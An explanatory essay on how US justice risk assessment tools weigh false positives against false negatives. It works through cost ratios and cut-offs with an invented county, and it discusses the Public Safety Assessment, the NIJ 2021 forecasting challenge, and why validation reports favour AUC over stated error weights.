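# False Positives and False Negatives in US Justice Risk Assessment: Whether Tools Weigh Them, and What Validation Reports Measure Instead

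## The two errors and the question of their weight

A risk assessment tool is a scoring method that sorts people by their predicted chance of a bad outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, probation departments, parole boards and prisons across the United States use these tools to help decide whom to release before trial, how closely to supervise someone on probation, and who may leave prison early. Most are actuarial, meaning that staff add up points for recorded facts such as age and past convictions instead of relying on their own impression of the person. The criminologist Richard Berk, in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions*, dates the first parole forecasts to the 1920s.

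Risk assessment tools make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person flagged as high risk who does not have the predicted outcome, and a false negative is a person not flagged who does. With any given tool, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so its choice of the score at which to flag people implies a judgement about how bad each error is. The cost ratio is the number of times worse the agency considers one false negative to be than one false positive. At a cost ratio of 5, failing to flag one person who is later arrested counts as badly as flagging five people who are not.

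### From points to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its point tables are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it for the period between arrest and trial. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, as do many counties and cities elsewhere. (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is the project that trains and advises those places.)

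Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for a non-violent offence while another charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date in the past two years. Under the tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), he gets seven points towards the prediction of a new arrest: two for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. Seven points convert to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. He gets four points towards the prediction of a missed court date, which convert to a 4. A separate count for violent arrest gives him two points, too few to raise the tool's "violence flag".

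These scores have no consequence until a local policy assigns one. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has a grid that places his two scores at Risk Level 4 of 5, where the recommendation is release under intensive supervision. If he had missed two recent court dates instead of one, he would be at Level 5, and the recommendation would be a detention hearing. The judge makes the decision in either case.

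The people who set the points are usually not the people who draw the grid. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises that a team of local officials, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail staff, fill in every box of the grid based on the law, the research and the available resources. APPR recommends keeping detention out of the grid because statutes govern who is eligible for it, but New Orleans included a detention hearing in its top level. APPR also warns that a place new to the PSA does not yet know how often its own people at each score miss court or are arrested. The team therefore draws its first lines before it can count the errors they will produce, and APPR asks it to revise the lines once the data come in.

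Elsewhere, an agency's capacity may determine the cut-offs, the scores at which one risk level ends and the next begins. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *What Is Risk Assessment*, a page on the US Justice Department's website, acknowledges that there is little empirical guidance on where to put them. It advises agencies to consider their resources, because labeling far more people high risk than an agency can manage does not help staff choose among them. This is sensible, but it lets the number of available officers or beds determine how many people are flagged, without anyone having to consider how bad it is to flag someone wrongly.

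The body that would have to ask how to weigh the two errors depends on the stage of the process. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* (2017) surveyed officials and researchers from 43 states. Most states that answered used standard tools statewide for prison (89%), parole (90%) and probation (78%), while 54% left the choice of pretrial tool to local jurisdictions. Of the tools that states had bought from outside, 58% had no local validation, meaning that no one had compared the scores with what people in that state later did.

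### Counting the errors in one invented population

Suppose a county assesses 4,000 people who fall into four groups of 1,000, with true chances of a new arrest within a year of 5%, 15%, 30% and 60%. Over the year the police arrest 50, 150, 300 and 600 of them, 1,100 in all. The base rate, the share of all assessed people who have the outcome, is 27.5%. The county flags the two riskiest groups.

| | Arrested within the year | Not arrested | Total |
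|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 true positives | 1,100 false positives | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives | 1,800 true negatives | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,900 | 4,000 |

Three rates summarise the table, each with a different denominator. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged (900 of 1,100, or 82%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged (1,100 of 2,900, or 38%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (900 of 2,000, or 45%). The other 55% of flagged people were false positives. That sounds much worse than a false positive rate of 38%, but both percentages describe the same 1,100 people.

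The invented tool's estimates match the groups' true risks exactly, yet it still produces 1,300 errors, because most people with a 30% chance of arrest will not be arrested and some will. More detailed information might split the groups further, but some errors will remain as long as some people have a risk between 0% and 100%.

The county can move the cut-off. If it flags only the 60% group, false positives fall from 1,100 to 400 and false negatives rise from 200 to 500. The change spares 700 people a needless flag, but 300 more of the people the police later arrest go unflagged. The table doesn't show whether this is an improvement, because that depends on the cost ratio. Once the ratio is chosen, the cut-off follows by simple arithmetic.

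In the table, flagging the two riskier groups produces 1,100 false positives and 200 false negatives, or 5.5 false positives for each false negative. This error-count ratio does not measure how the county weighs the two errors. If another 1,000 people from the 5% group were added and the cut-off stayed the same, the ratio would drop to 4.4 without any change in the county's values.

Tables built from real cases cannot show whether a flag was right for someone who stayed in jail, because that person could not miss court or commit a crime in the community. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, discuss this as the "selective labels" problem, because researchers see outcomes only for the people whom a decision-maker released. The count of false positives therefore leaves out the people whom the error harmed most, those who were jailed because of a wrong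 flag.

### What each error costs

The harm done by a false positive depends on what happens to the person flagged. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that a person who gets a mentor or help finding work without needing it loses little, and the agency wastes some money. Detention or placement in a facility is more serious because it affects schooling, work, family and the chance of further trouble with the law.

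Before trial, the worst result of a false positive is time in jail. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, whose 2025 study appears in APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, compared people who spent more than seven days in pretrial detention with people who spent a day or less. Those held longer had roughly 50% higher odds of a missed court date or an arrest, and 36% higher odds of conviction. The study adjusted for differences between the groups but could not assign detention at random, so some of the gap may reflect who gets held. A systematic review, *The Pretrial Detention Penalty* (2023), likewise found a medium-sized effect of detention on convictions and guilty pleas and a smaller one on sentence length. If detention does lead to more arrests, false positives also harm the public.

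A false negative before trial can mean a new victim or only a missed hearing, which, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes, impedes the work of the courts. The same label covers these very different harms, and a cost ratio that suits violent crime would look strange if applied to missed hearings.

Estimates of harm from confinement are larger for young people. Baron, Jacob and Ryan (2023), in *Pretrial juvenile detention*, linked school records in Michigan to juvenile and adult criminal records and estimated that detention before a court date cuts young people's likelihood of finishing high school by 38% and raises their likelihood of an adult arrest by age 19 by 27%. Aizer and Doyle (2015), in *Juvenile Incarceration, Human Capital and Future Crime*, had the stronger design, using the random assignment of judges to over 35,000 young offenders in one large urban county. They also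 found that incarceration led to much lower school completion and much more adult imprisonment. Neither study isolates false positives, because both include young people who would have reoffended anyway. In youth court, as in adult court, a false negative is a person the court does not confine who then hurts someone.

The weight of each error is less obvious in probation, where a flag usually brings closer supervision rather than detention. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision* (2017) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned probationers with a raised likelihood of serious crime to intensive supervision (447 people) or ordinary supervision (385). After twelve months the two groups had offended equally often, but the closely supervised group had absconded more, broken more technical rules and gone to jail or prison more often. *Does Reducing Supervision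 for Low-risk Probationers Jeopardize Community Safety?* found that low-risk people on a light-touch caseload were less likely to lose their probation than similar people on regular caseloads. A needless flag on probation can therefore end in custody. A false negative counts only for the harm that a flag would have prevented, which may be small if closer supervision would not have stopped the crime.

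A parole denial can add months or years to a person's time in prison. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) treats the two errors evenly, noting that needless detention victimises prisoners and their families and that wrongful release adds to the number of crime victims. On the frequency of needless detention, Laqueur and Copus estimated that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate between 2012 and 2015 without raising the arrest rate, even if the people it turned down were twice as risky as their model predicted. These errors were the board's rather than a tool's, since the board had risk scores in front of it but could also legally consider matters other than risk.

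Federal prisons attach a more modest benefit to the score from their tool, PATTERN, which sorts prisoners into four levels of risk. Eligible prisoners earn time credits that bring forward their move to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that those at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have the credits applied. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the warden must find, among other things, that the person is unlikely to reoffend. Prisoners wrongly rated medium or high risk (false positives) must therefore convince the warden that they are unlikely to reoffend, despite their score, or stay in prison longer. Those wrongly rated lower risk (false negatives) move out early and then offend.

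The harms of the two errors also differ in who notices them. Russell observes that false positives do many smaller harms to separate individuals, while one bad release can upset a whole community, which gives officials a reason to intervene too much. An agency that never discusses how to weigh the two errors is therefore unlikely to be neutral between them.

### Whether anyone sets the weight

Russell claimed in a 2020 paper that most justice systems take no explicit stance on which error is worse, or by how much. That claim, the one that most needs checking here, rests on a scan of validation reports, which compare a tool's scores with what people later did. Russell found that these reports concentrate on overall accuracy, usually measured by the AUC (a measure of how well a tool ranks people) or simple correlations. Berk had made a related complaint about parole forecasts, whose builders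 almost always treated the two errors as equally serious without asking whether they were. Software makes this easy because, as Russell notes, common machine-learning packages weight both errors equally by default, and keeping the default is also a decision.

The claim is plausible but thinly supported. Russell does not say how many reports the scan covered or how they were chosen, and names only two as examples of reports that do not discuss errors, both on tools for young people. A weight might also appear somewhere other than a validation report. An agency could have set one when it commissioned the tool, or a policy team could have debated one while drawing a grid, and the later report might not mention it.

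Russell (2021), in *The Limits of Computation in Solving Equity Trade-Offs in Machine Learning*, calls cut-offs "more a facet of mission and values than of computation" and asks whether a false positive does more harm to Black youths in a system that already over-represents them. If it does, using one ratio for everybody to weigh false positives against false negatives would be too crude. That is a reason for an agency to debate its ratio and perhaps set several, but a poor reason to leave the ratio unstated, because a cut-off gives the two errors some relative weight whether or not anyone chose it.

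Testing Russell's claim requires separating three situations that are easy to run together:

- **Stated weight.** An accountable body, such as a court, an agency or a legislature, has put a cost ratio in writing.
- **Implied weight.** Nobody has stated a ratio, but the agency's cut-off falls at a known level of risk, so a reader can work out the ratio that would justify it.
- **No weight.** The documents may report error rates or may leave them out, but they attach no weight to either error and give no cut-off from which to derive one.

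Only a stated weight counts against Russell's claim. An implied weight is consistent with it, since officials can apply a ratio for years without knowing what it is. The New Orleans grid belongs in the "no weight" category because it marks the point where supervision changes to a detention hearing but gives no rates of arrest or missed court dates on either side of that point.

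## How a weight on errors becomes a cut-off

An agency that knows its cost ratio can work out its cut-off with a little algebra. Suppose it counts one false positive as one unit of harm and one false negative as R units, so that R is the cost ratio. It is considering a person whose chance of a new arrest is p. If the agency flags this person, it makes an error only if no arrest follows. The chance of that is 1 − p, so the expected harm of flagging is 1 − p units. If the agency does not flag the person, it makes an error only if an arrest follows, and the expected harm is p × R units. Flagging does less harm when p × R is larger than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

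p > 1 / (1 + R)

At a cost ratio of 3, one false negative counts as much as three false positives, and the agency should flag anyone whose risk is above 1/4, or 25%. If four people each have a risk of exactly 25%, flagging all of them produces three false positives on average, and flagging none produces one false negative on average. These outcomes count equally, so the agency has no reason to prefer either.

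In the invented county, the four groups of 1,000 people have risks of 5%, 15%, 30% and 60%, so each cost ratio determines which groups to flag.

| Cost ratio | Cut-off | Groups the county should flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2.6 | 28% | 30% and 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 15%, 30% and 60% |
| 20 | 5% | All four |

The last cut-off is 4.8% before rounding, just under the risk of the lowest-risk group. A county that considered one missed arrest as bad as 20 needless flags would therefore flag all 4,000 people, and the tool would make no difference to who is flagged. Whether a ratio of 20 is extreme depends on how common the outcome is.

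Adding up the harm gives the same answers as the rule. At a cost ratio of 3, the totals are:

| Groups flagged | False positives | False negatives | Total harm in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| 60% | 400 | 500 | 1,900 |
| 30% and 60% | 1,100 | 200 | 1,700 |
| 15%, 30% and 60% | 1,950 | 50 | 2,100 |
| All four | 2,900 | 0 | 2,900 |

Flagging the top two groups does the least harm, as the rule predicts, because 25% lies between 15% and 30%.

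Analysts often write this total with rates instead of counts, and it is easy to attach a rate to the wrong group. False negatives come only from people who have the outcome, so their number is the size of that group times (1 − sensitivity). False positives come only from people who do not have the outcome, so their number is the size of that group times the false positive rate. The correct formula is:

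Total harm = R × (people with the outcome) × (1 − sensitivity) + (people without the outcome) × (false positive rate)

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) prints the formula with the two group sizes swapped. For the county at a cost ratio of 3, the printed version gives its lowest total, 1,100, when everyone is flagged. The paper's formula for finding the best cut-off on a graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate has the same swap. The correct slope at the best point is the number of people without the outcome divided by R times the number with it. The error does not affect the paper's main claim on this subject, that any cut-off implies a judgement about the relative cost of the two errors.

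### Reading the weight back from a cut-off

The same algebra works in reverse. If an agency flags everyone above a risk of t, the cost ratio that would justify its choice is:

R = (1 − t) / t

A cut-off of 25% implies a ratio of 3, which means that the agency weighs a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive. A cut-off of 75% implies the reverse, a ratio of one third.

Most tools have only a few levels, so the same flagging decision usually fits a range of cost ratios. In the invented county, flagging the top two groups is the best choice for any cut-off between 15% and 30%, or any cost ratio from 2.3 to 5.7. Someone who knows only that the county flags these groups cannot tell which ratio its officials have in mind, if any. An official who favours a ratio of 3 and a colleague who favours 5 would flag the same people, so they do not have to agree on a ratio.

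Wheeler's *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools* describes a real police department that used a tool to predict violence. Its analysts reviewed the 1,000 people with the highest scores in a sample of over 200,000. Those 1,000 included 30 of the 100 people who turned out to be violent, and reviewing 6,000 would have caught 60. Reviewing 1,000 people instead of nobody adds 970 false positives and removes 30 false negatives, so it is worthwhile only if a false negative is at least 32 times as bad as a false positive. Going from 1,000 to 6,000 adds 4,970 false positives and removes another 30 false negatives, which requires a ratio of about 166. The department's practice is therefore consistent with any ratio between 32 and 166. These ratios are much higher than the county's, but here a false positive takes up only some of an analyst's time.

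Wheeler worked from counts of people and outcomes. Working from a score alone is riskier because the formula works only if t is a true probability. The scores must be calibrated, so that about 25 in 100 people scored at 25% have the outcome. If a tool gave everyone a score of half their true risk, a cut-off of 25% would fall at a true risk of 50%, and a reader would infer a cost ratio of 3 when the cut-off implied 1.

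Wheeler's *Setting the threshold for bail decisions* suggests that officials could set the cut-off by deciding how many crimes by released defendants they will accept. In nearly 3,000 cases from data published by the news organisation ProPublica, a limit of 200 expected crimes meant detaining the 1,500 people whose predicted risk was above 36%. That cut-off treats releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime as about 1.8 times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. But Wheeler warns that the model overestimated crime in this sample. If the true risk at the cut-off were 24%, officials would in fact be acting on a ratio of about 3.2.

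A points scale such as the PSA's 1 to 6 has no probabilities attached until someone measures how often people at each score are arrested or miss court. Even then, the average rate in the lowest flagged level is slightly too high to serve as t, because the cut-off lies at the bottom of that level, so using the average makes the implied ratio look smaller than it is.

### The ratio of costs and the ratio of errors

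If the invented county flags the top two groups, it makes 5.5 false positives for each false negative. That ratio falls within the range of cost ratios that justify this choice, 2.3 to 5.7, but only by coincidence. If the county flagged the top three groups, it would make 39 false positives for each false negative, but the cost ratios that justify that choice run only from 5.7 to 19.

The two numbers differ because a cost ratio applies to the last people flagged, while an error-count ratio covers everyone. Extending the flag to the 30% group adds 700 false positives and removes 300 false negatives, or about 2.3 false positives for each false negative avoided. The county should flag this group if its cost ratio is higher than 2.3, regardless of the errors it was already making in the other groups.

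Lawyers have made the same mistake about standards of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cost ratio is 0.1, and jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure of guilt. According to the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence, the legal scholar John Kaplan introduced this way of deriving a standard of proof in 1968. Many scholars later assumed that a 91% standard would produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

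In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) showed that a 91% standard of proof need not produce Blackstone's ratio of ten wrongful acquittals to one wrongful conviction. The ratio of errors depends on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on how many defendants are guilty, and the same standard can produce any ratio. Suppose each of 1,000 defendants is 95% likely to be guilty on the evidence. Juries applying the standard would convict them all, producing 50 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.

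DeKay proposed keeping the probability standard and no longer seeking a particular ratio of errors. A later article, *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018), takes a compatible view, treating judges' statements of such ratios as estimates of how bad each error is. On that reading, a ten-to-one ratio implies the 91% standard, but the errors themselves should not be expected to occur at ten to one.

DeKay's objection applies to the way Richard Berk, who argued for weighing the two errors explicitly in his work on parole forecasts, uses "cost ratio". In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2018), Berk, Bleich and colleagues predicted missed court dates among people released after arraignment in a large metropolitan area. Jail space was short there, so they provisionally treated a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, which they described as broadly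 in line with what local officials wanted. This is a cost ratio of 0.5, which gives a cut-off of 67% under the rule.

They first applied that cut-off to a standard logistic regression model and tested it on 500 cases. The model wrongly flagged 2 people and failed to flag 192 of the 198 who missed court, which they considered almost no help. For their own method, they looked for a model that made about two false negatives for every false positive, and rejected models that strayed too far from that target. The model they chose made 141 false negatives and 57 false positives in the test cases, or about 2.5 to 1, and they presented this as a close match to the 2-to-1 cost ratio. In decision theory, however, 2.5 to 1 is a ratio of error counts, not a cost ratio. The two results differ partly because the models differ, but also because the two procedures had different aims.

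If a false positive counts as two units of harm and a false negative as one, a cost ratio of 0.5, the chosen model's errors add up to 255 units. Flagging nobody would have added up to 208, because 208 people in that test missed court. At this ratio, flagging someone reduces expected harm only if their risk of missing court is above 67%, but only 54% of the 124 people the model flagged missed court. The model does better than flagging nobody only if the cost ratio is above 0.85, which is close to treating the two errors as equally harmful.

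One argument for Berk's approach is that officials may find it easier to say how many missed court dates they would accept for each needless flag than to assign a weight to either error. Berk and colleagues also doubted that the standard model's scores were real probabilities, and the 67% cut-off is justified only if they are. But a target for error counts means something different whenever the base rate or the quality of the predictions changes. Three of the paper's authors worked for Philadelphia's adult probation department, so a reader who finds a ratio from Philadelphia needs to check whether it compares error counts or weights.

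### Cut-offs, training and software defaults

An analyst can apply the weight by moving the cut-off on a model's scores or by training the model on weighted data. To weight false negatives three times as heavily as false positives in training, the analyst counts each person who had the outcome, such as an arrest, three times. In a group of 100 people whose true risk is 25%, the 25 who were arrested then count as 75, the same as the 75 who were not, so the model gives the whole group a score of 50%. A 50% cut-off on these scores therefore flags people whose true risk is above 25%. If the model fits well, this leads to the same decisions as a 25% cut-off on the scores from unweighted data.

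After training with weights, the scores are no longer chances of arrest, so applying the formula for the implied ratio to the 50% cut-off would give 1 instead of 3. An analyst who also lowered the cut-off to 25% would count the weight twice. The agency would then flag everyone whose true risk was above 10%, which corresponds to an implied ratio of 9.

If the analyst does neither, the software's default applies, which Russell noted is commonly an equal weighting, or a cost ratio of 1. Berk and colleagues describe a cut-off of 0.50 as the widespread default for logistic regression and add that weighting the errors equally usually conflicts with the preferences of the people who will use the forecasts. An agency can make the same assumption when it chooses between tools by their accuracy, the share of people they classify correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo,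 Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 people, 20 of whom have the outcome, and a false negative nine times as bad as a false positive. A tool that flags nobody is 80% accurate, while a tool that finds 15 of the 20 people and wrongly flags 30 others is 65% accurate. If a false positive counts as one unit of harm, the first tool's errors total 180 units and the second's total 75.

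### The 2021 forecasting challenge

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, ran a contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested for a new crime in their first, second and third years after release. The rules in NIJ's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* awarded most of the $723,000 in prizes for accuracy, measured by the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome. That measure requires no cut-off, so most of the prizes do not illustrate this default, although the contest seems at first to be an official example of it.

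Six prizes of $12,500 also took racial fairness into account. For these, NIJ turned each forecast into a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5, compared the false positive rates of Black and white parolees, and reduced an entry's accuracy score in proportion to the difference.

A cut-off of 0.5 implies a cost ratio of 1. The rules give no reason for choosing 0.5, though they do state that NIJ was not presenting its measures as the best ones. In the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Webinar Transcript*, a staff member explains that the team compared false positives because those were the errors it most wanted to reduce. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) adds that wrongly labelling people high risk can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes. NIJ was therefore more concerned about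 false positives, but that concern did not determine the cut-off.

About 30% of the parolees in the published data were arrested in the first year, so few forecasts reached the cut-off of 0.5. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, lowered every forecast above the cut-off to 0.4999. This flagged nobody, so both groups had a false positive rate of zero and the entry escaped any penalty. On held-out test data, this scored as well as or better than more elaborate methods. They used it in their forecasts for women and placed first, third and second in the three rounds, but noted that a forecast that identifies no one as high risk is useless in practice.

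Another winning team did the same thing, as Circo and Wheeler (2022) describe in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*. Wheeler's (2022) blog post about the paper, *New paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*, drew the lesson that with fairness penalties "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for". The trick did not decide every prize. White and colleagues found that 4 of the 15 winning places for women's forecasts carried a penalty, as did 11 of the 15 for men's. The penalties on winning entries were small, but winning scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place, as White, Rief and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*.

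NIJ did not explain the challenge's 0.5 threshold, and the challenge is a poor example of an agency weighing the two errors. It used old records, so no one's supervision depended on the forecasts. Its fairness penalty ignored false negatives and counted false positives only when their rates differed by race. Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, complained that a threshold of 0.5 "does not make sense in practice". That is a fair criticism for supervision, since a parole office using this threshold would flag very few people, but NIJ never proposed that a parole office should use it.

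### Costs that vary with the person and the intervention

The cut-off rule weighs all false negatives equally, whether the person missed a hearing or shot someone, and it weighs all false positives equally too. An agency can partly address this by estimating the risk of each outcome separately and giving each its own ratio, as Wheeler suggests for violent and property crime. People also differ in ways an agency cannot weigh one by one, such as how much a week in jail would harm them.

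Legal scholars had this argument about standards of proof and answered it by setting the standard for a class of cases. DeKay cites the law professor Laurence Tribe, who expected lawmakers to choose a standard for the whole trial system. DeKay also cites *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that courts must fix the standard in advance so that both sides know how the risk of error will be divided between them. A justice agency could do the same for each type of decision. This answers the worry about individuals better than it answers Russell's worry about Black youths, which may call for separate ratios.

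How much an agency loses by using an average is partly an empirical question. Lombardo and colleagues examined many combinations of base rates and costs in which the harm of an error varied from case to case. In almost all of them, a measure built on a single cost ratio stayed closely aligned with the true total harm. They studied classification in general, so a court would still need to check the result against its own cases.

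Differences between interventions matter more, because the same score can lead to a phone reminder or a jail cell. In Wheeler's bail example, the average crime costs $10,000 and 90 days in jail costs $4,700. Releasing someone with a 30% chance of committing a crime has an expected cost of $3,000, so release is cheaper. Detention becomes worthwhile only when that chance is above 47%. The figures are made up and leave out lost wages, which would raise the cut-off.

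Wheeler also counts the $4,700 for everyone jailed, including people who would have committed a crime, reasoning that jail harms them just as much. This seems to break the rule, which counts harm only when the agency makes an error. The rule still holds if each cost is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. DeKay defines cost this way, as do Lombardo and colleagues. A false positive then costs $4,700, and a false negative costs $10,000 minus the $4,700 that jail would have cost, or $5,300. The cost ratio is 1.13, and the cut-off is again 47%.

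When costs are defined this way, an agency should detain no one if the crime would cost less than the detention, however high the risk. This is not apparent from a ratio alone. DeKay notes that in trials, too, a penalty may be so severe that acquitting even a guilty defendant is better. Supervision can also be unjustified because it is ineffective. Intensive supervision did not reduce offending in the probation trial described earlier, so its cost ratio is close to zero, and no realistic score would justify it as a way to reduce offending.

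### Detention and the outcome it prevents

The rule needs p to be the chance that a person will be arrested if released. This creates a selective labels problem, because a court that detains the people it flags can observe its false negatives but not its false positives. Berk and colleagues, for instance, had to drop people who spent most of the follow-up period in jail. Wheeler considers the selective labels problem fatal for any bail policy that aims for a particular false positive rate.

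This problem does less damage to a policy based on a cut-off, because the court does not need to count the needless detentions. It only needs to estimate the risk of the people it is considering and weigh that against the harm of jailing them. It can base the estimate on similar people whom judges released, and test the calibration of the scores on new releases. If detention also makes later arrests more likely, as the studies of pretrial and juvenile detention suggest, the court can include that in the harm of a flag, which raises the cut-off.

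The reply fails where judges released nobody comparable, or where they released people for reasons that affected the risk but are missing from the records. The evidence is probably worst at the top of the scale, where judges detain nearly everyone. It should be better around the cut-off, provided judges sometimes depart from the recommendation in both directions. The risk at the cut-off is the figure needed to work out the implied ratio.

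## What AUC, correlations and calibration measure, and what they leave out

According to Russell's scan, validation reports mainly use the AUC and correlations. An analyst can compute both without knowing the risk at the cut-off, or even where the cut-off is.

### Measuring how well a tool ranks people

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, a graph of a tool's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

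The AUC for the invented county comes from pairing each of the 1,100 arrested people with each of the 2,900 others, which gives 3,190,000 pairs. The tool ranks a pair correctly if the arrested person has the higher score.

| Risk group | Arrested | Not arrested, in lower groups | Pairs ranked correctly | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 2,500 | 1,500,000 | 240,000 |
| 30% | 300 | 1,800 | 540,000 | 210,000 |
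| 15% | 150 | 950 | 142,500 | 127,500 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 47,500 |
| Total | 1,100 | | 2,182,500 | 625,000 |

A tie counts as half a correct pair. The total is therefore 2,495,000 pairs out of 3,190,000, and the AUC is 0.78.

A correlation measures much the same thing on a different scale. If the four groups are risk levels 1 to 4, the average level is 3.32 for the people the police arrested and 2.19 for the others. The correlation is the difference between these averages (1.13) times the standard deviation of the outcome (0.447), divided by the standard deviation of the levels (1.118), which comes to 0.45.

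| Groups flagged | AUC | Correlation | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.45 | 400 | 500 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1,100 | 200 |
| 15%, 30% and 60% | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1,950 | 50 |

The AUC and the correlation are the same in every row because neither calculation uses the cut-off. Someone with only these two numbers could not tell whether a county flags 1,000 people or 3,000.

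The AUC does change if the analyst computes it from the flag instead of the four levels. It is 0.70 when the flag covers only the top group, 0.72 when it covers the top two and 0.64 when it covers the top three. Computed this way, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and the share of people without the outcome whom the tool did not flag.

### Odds ratios and rates at each level

Validation reports often add an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the outcome in a higher-risk group with the odds in a lower-risk one. If the county flags the top two groups, the odds of arrest are 900 to 1,100 among flagged people and 200 to 1,800 among the rest, so the odds ratio is 7.4. If it flags only the top group, the odds ratio is 7.5. These ratios are nearly identical, though the two policies produce very different errors.

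Failure rates at each risk level are more useful. *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025), a study by Zach Hamilton Consulting of the tool Minnesota uses to assess people leaving prison, checks for a "stairstep" effect, meaning that each higher risk level has a higher reoffending rate. The invented county's rates of 5%, 15%, 30% and 60% pass this test. Rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% would also pass, so the test cannot show whether the risk at a level justifies the restrictions that come with it.

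But if a report gives the rate and the number of people at every level, a reader can rebuild the table of errors for any cut-off between levels, calculate the AUC, and find the range of cost ratios that would justify the agency's choice. The reader can't work back from an AUC of 0.78 to the rates, because many different sets of rates produce that AUC.

### Why researchers adopted the AUC

The AUC solved a problem in research on violence. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, recalls a much-quoted verdict by the law professor John Monahan from about two decades earlier, that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence. The share of correct predictions depends on their skill, but also on how common violence is among the people they assess and how readily they predict it.

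Suppose another county also has 2,900 people whom the police do not arrest, but only 110 whom they do, with each group spread over the four levels in the same proportions as before. The tool's sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC are unchanged. But if the county flags the top two levels, the police arrest only 90 of the 1,190 flagged people, so positive predictive value falls from 45% to 8%. The correlation also falls, from 0.45 to 0.20. Two places can therefore report very different correlations for a tool that ranks people equally well in both.

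Mossman (1994) argued in *Assessing Predictions of Violence* that debate over such predictions had suffered from accuracy measures that did not control for base rates or for a bias towards certain outcomes. In *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions* (1994), he warned that two-by-two tables of true and false predictions conflate the ability to detect future violence with the level of risk, and he recommended ROC analysis instead.

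According to the history in Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, machine-learning researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s objected that accuracy treats all errors as equally important and misleads when one outcome is rare. Many adopted the AUC instead because they could calculate it without specifying how serious each type of error was, which they often thought was unknown or hard to quantify. In both fields, the AUC appealed to researchers because they could compare methods without first agreeing on how serious each type of error was.

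Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the separation with breast cancer screening. Suppose that a doctor who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 cancers and alarms 50 healthy women. The doctor's ability to tell the two kinds of patient apart need not have changed at all. Which threshold is better, they say, calls for an analysis of costs and benefits. (By the rule in the previous section, 5% implies a cost ratio of 19 and 2% a ratio of 49.)

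Swets and colleagues therefore proposed measuring accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, and the strictness of the chosen threshold by the slope of the curve at that point. They criticised older measures of accuracy for lacking a companion measure of the threshold, and observed that few researchers had evaluated methods for choosing a threshold.

The slope of the ROC curve would have been valuable in validation reports because it reveals the relative weight a cutoff gives to false positives and false negatives. The slope drops from 1.13 to 0.47 at the point where the invented county flags its top two groups. The county has 2.64 people without the outcome for each person with it. Dividing 2.64 by the two slopes gives 2.3 and 5.7, the same range of cost ratios as before. Researchers who report only the AUC have adopted half of the proposal and left out the slope.

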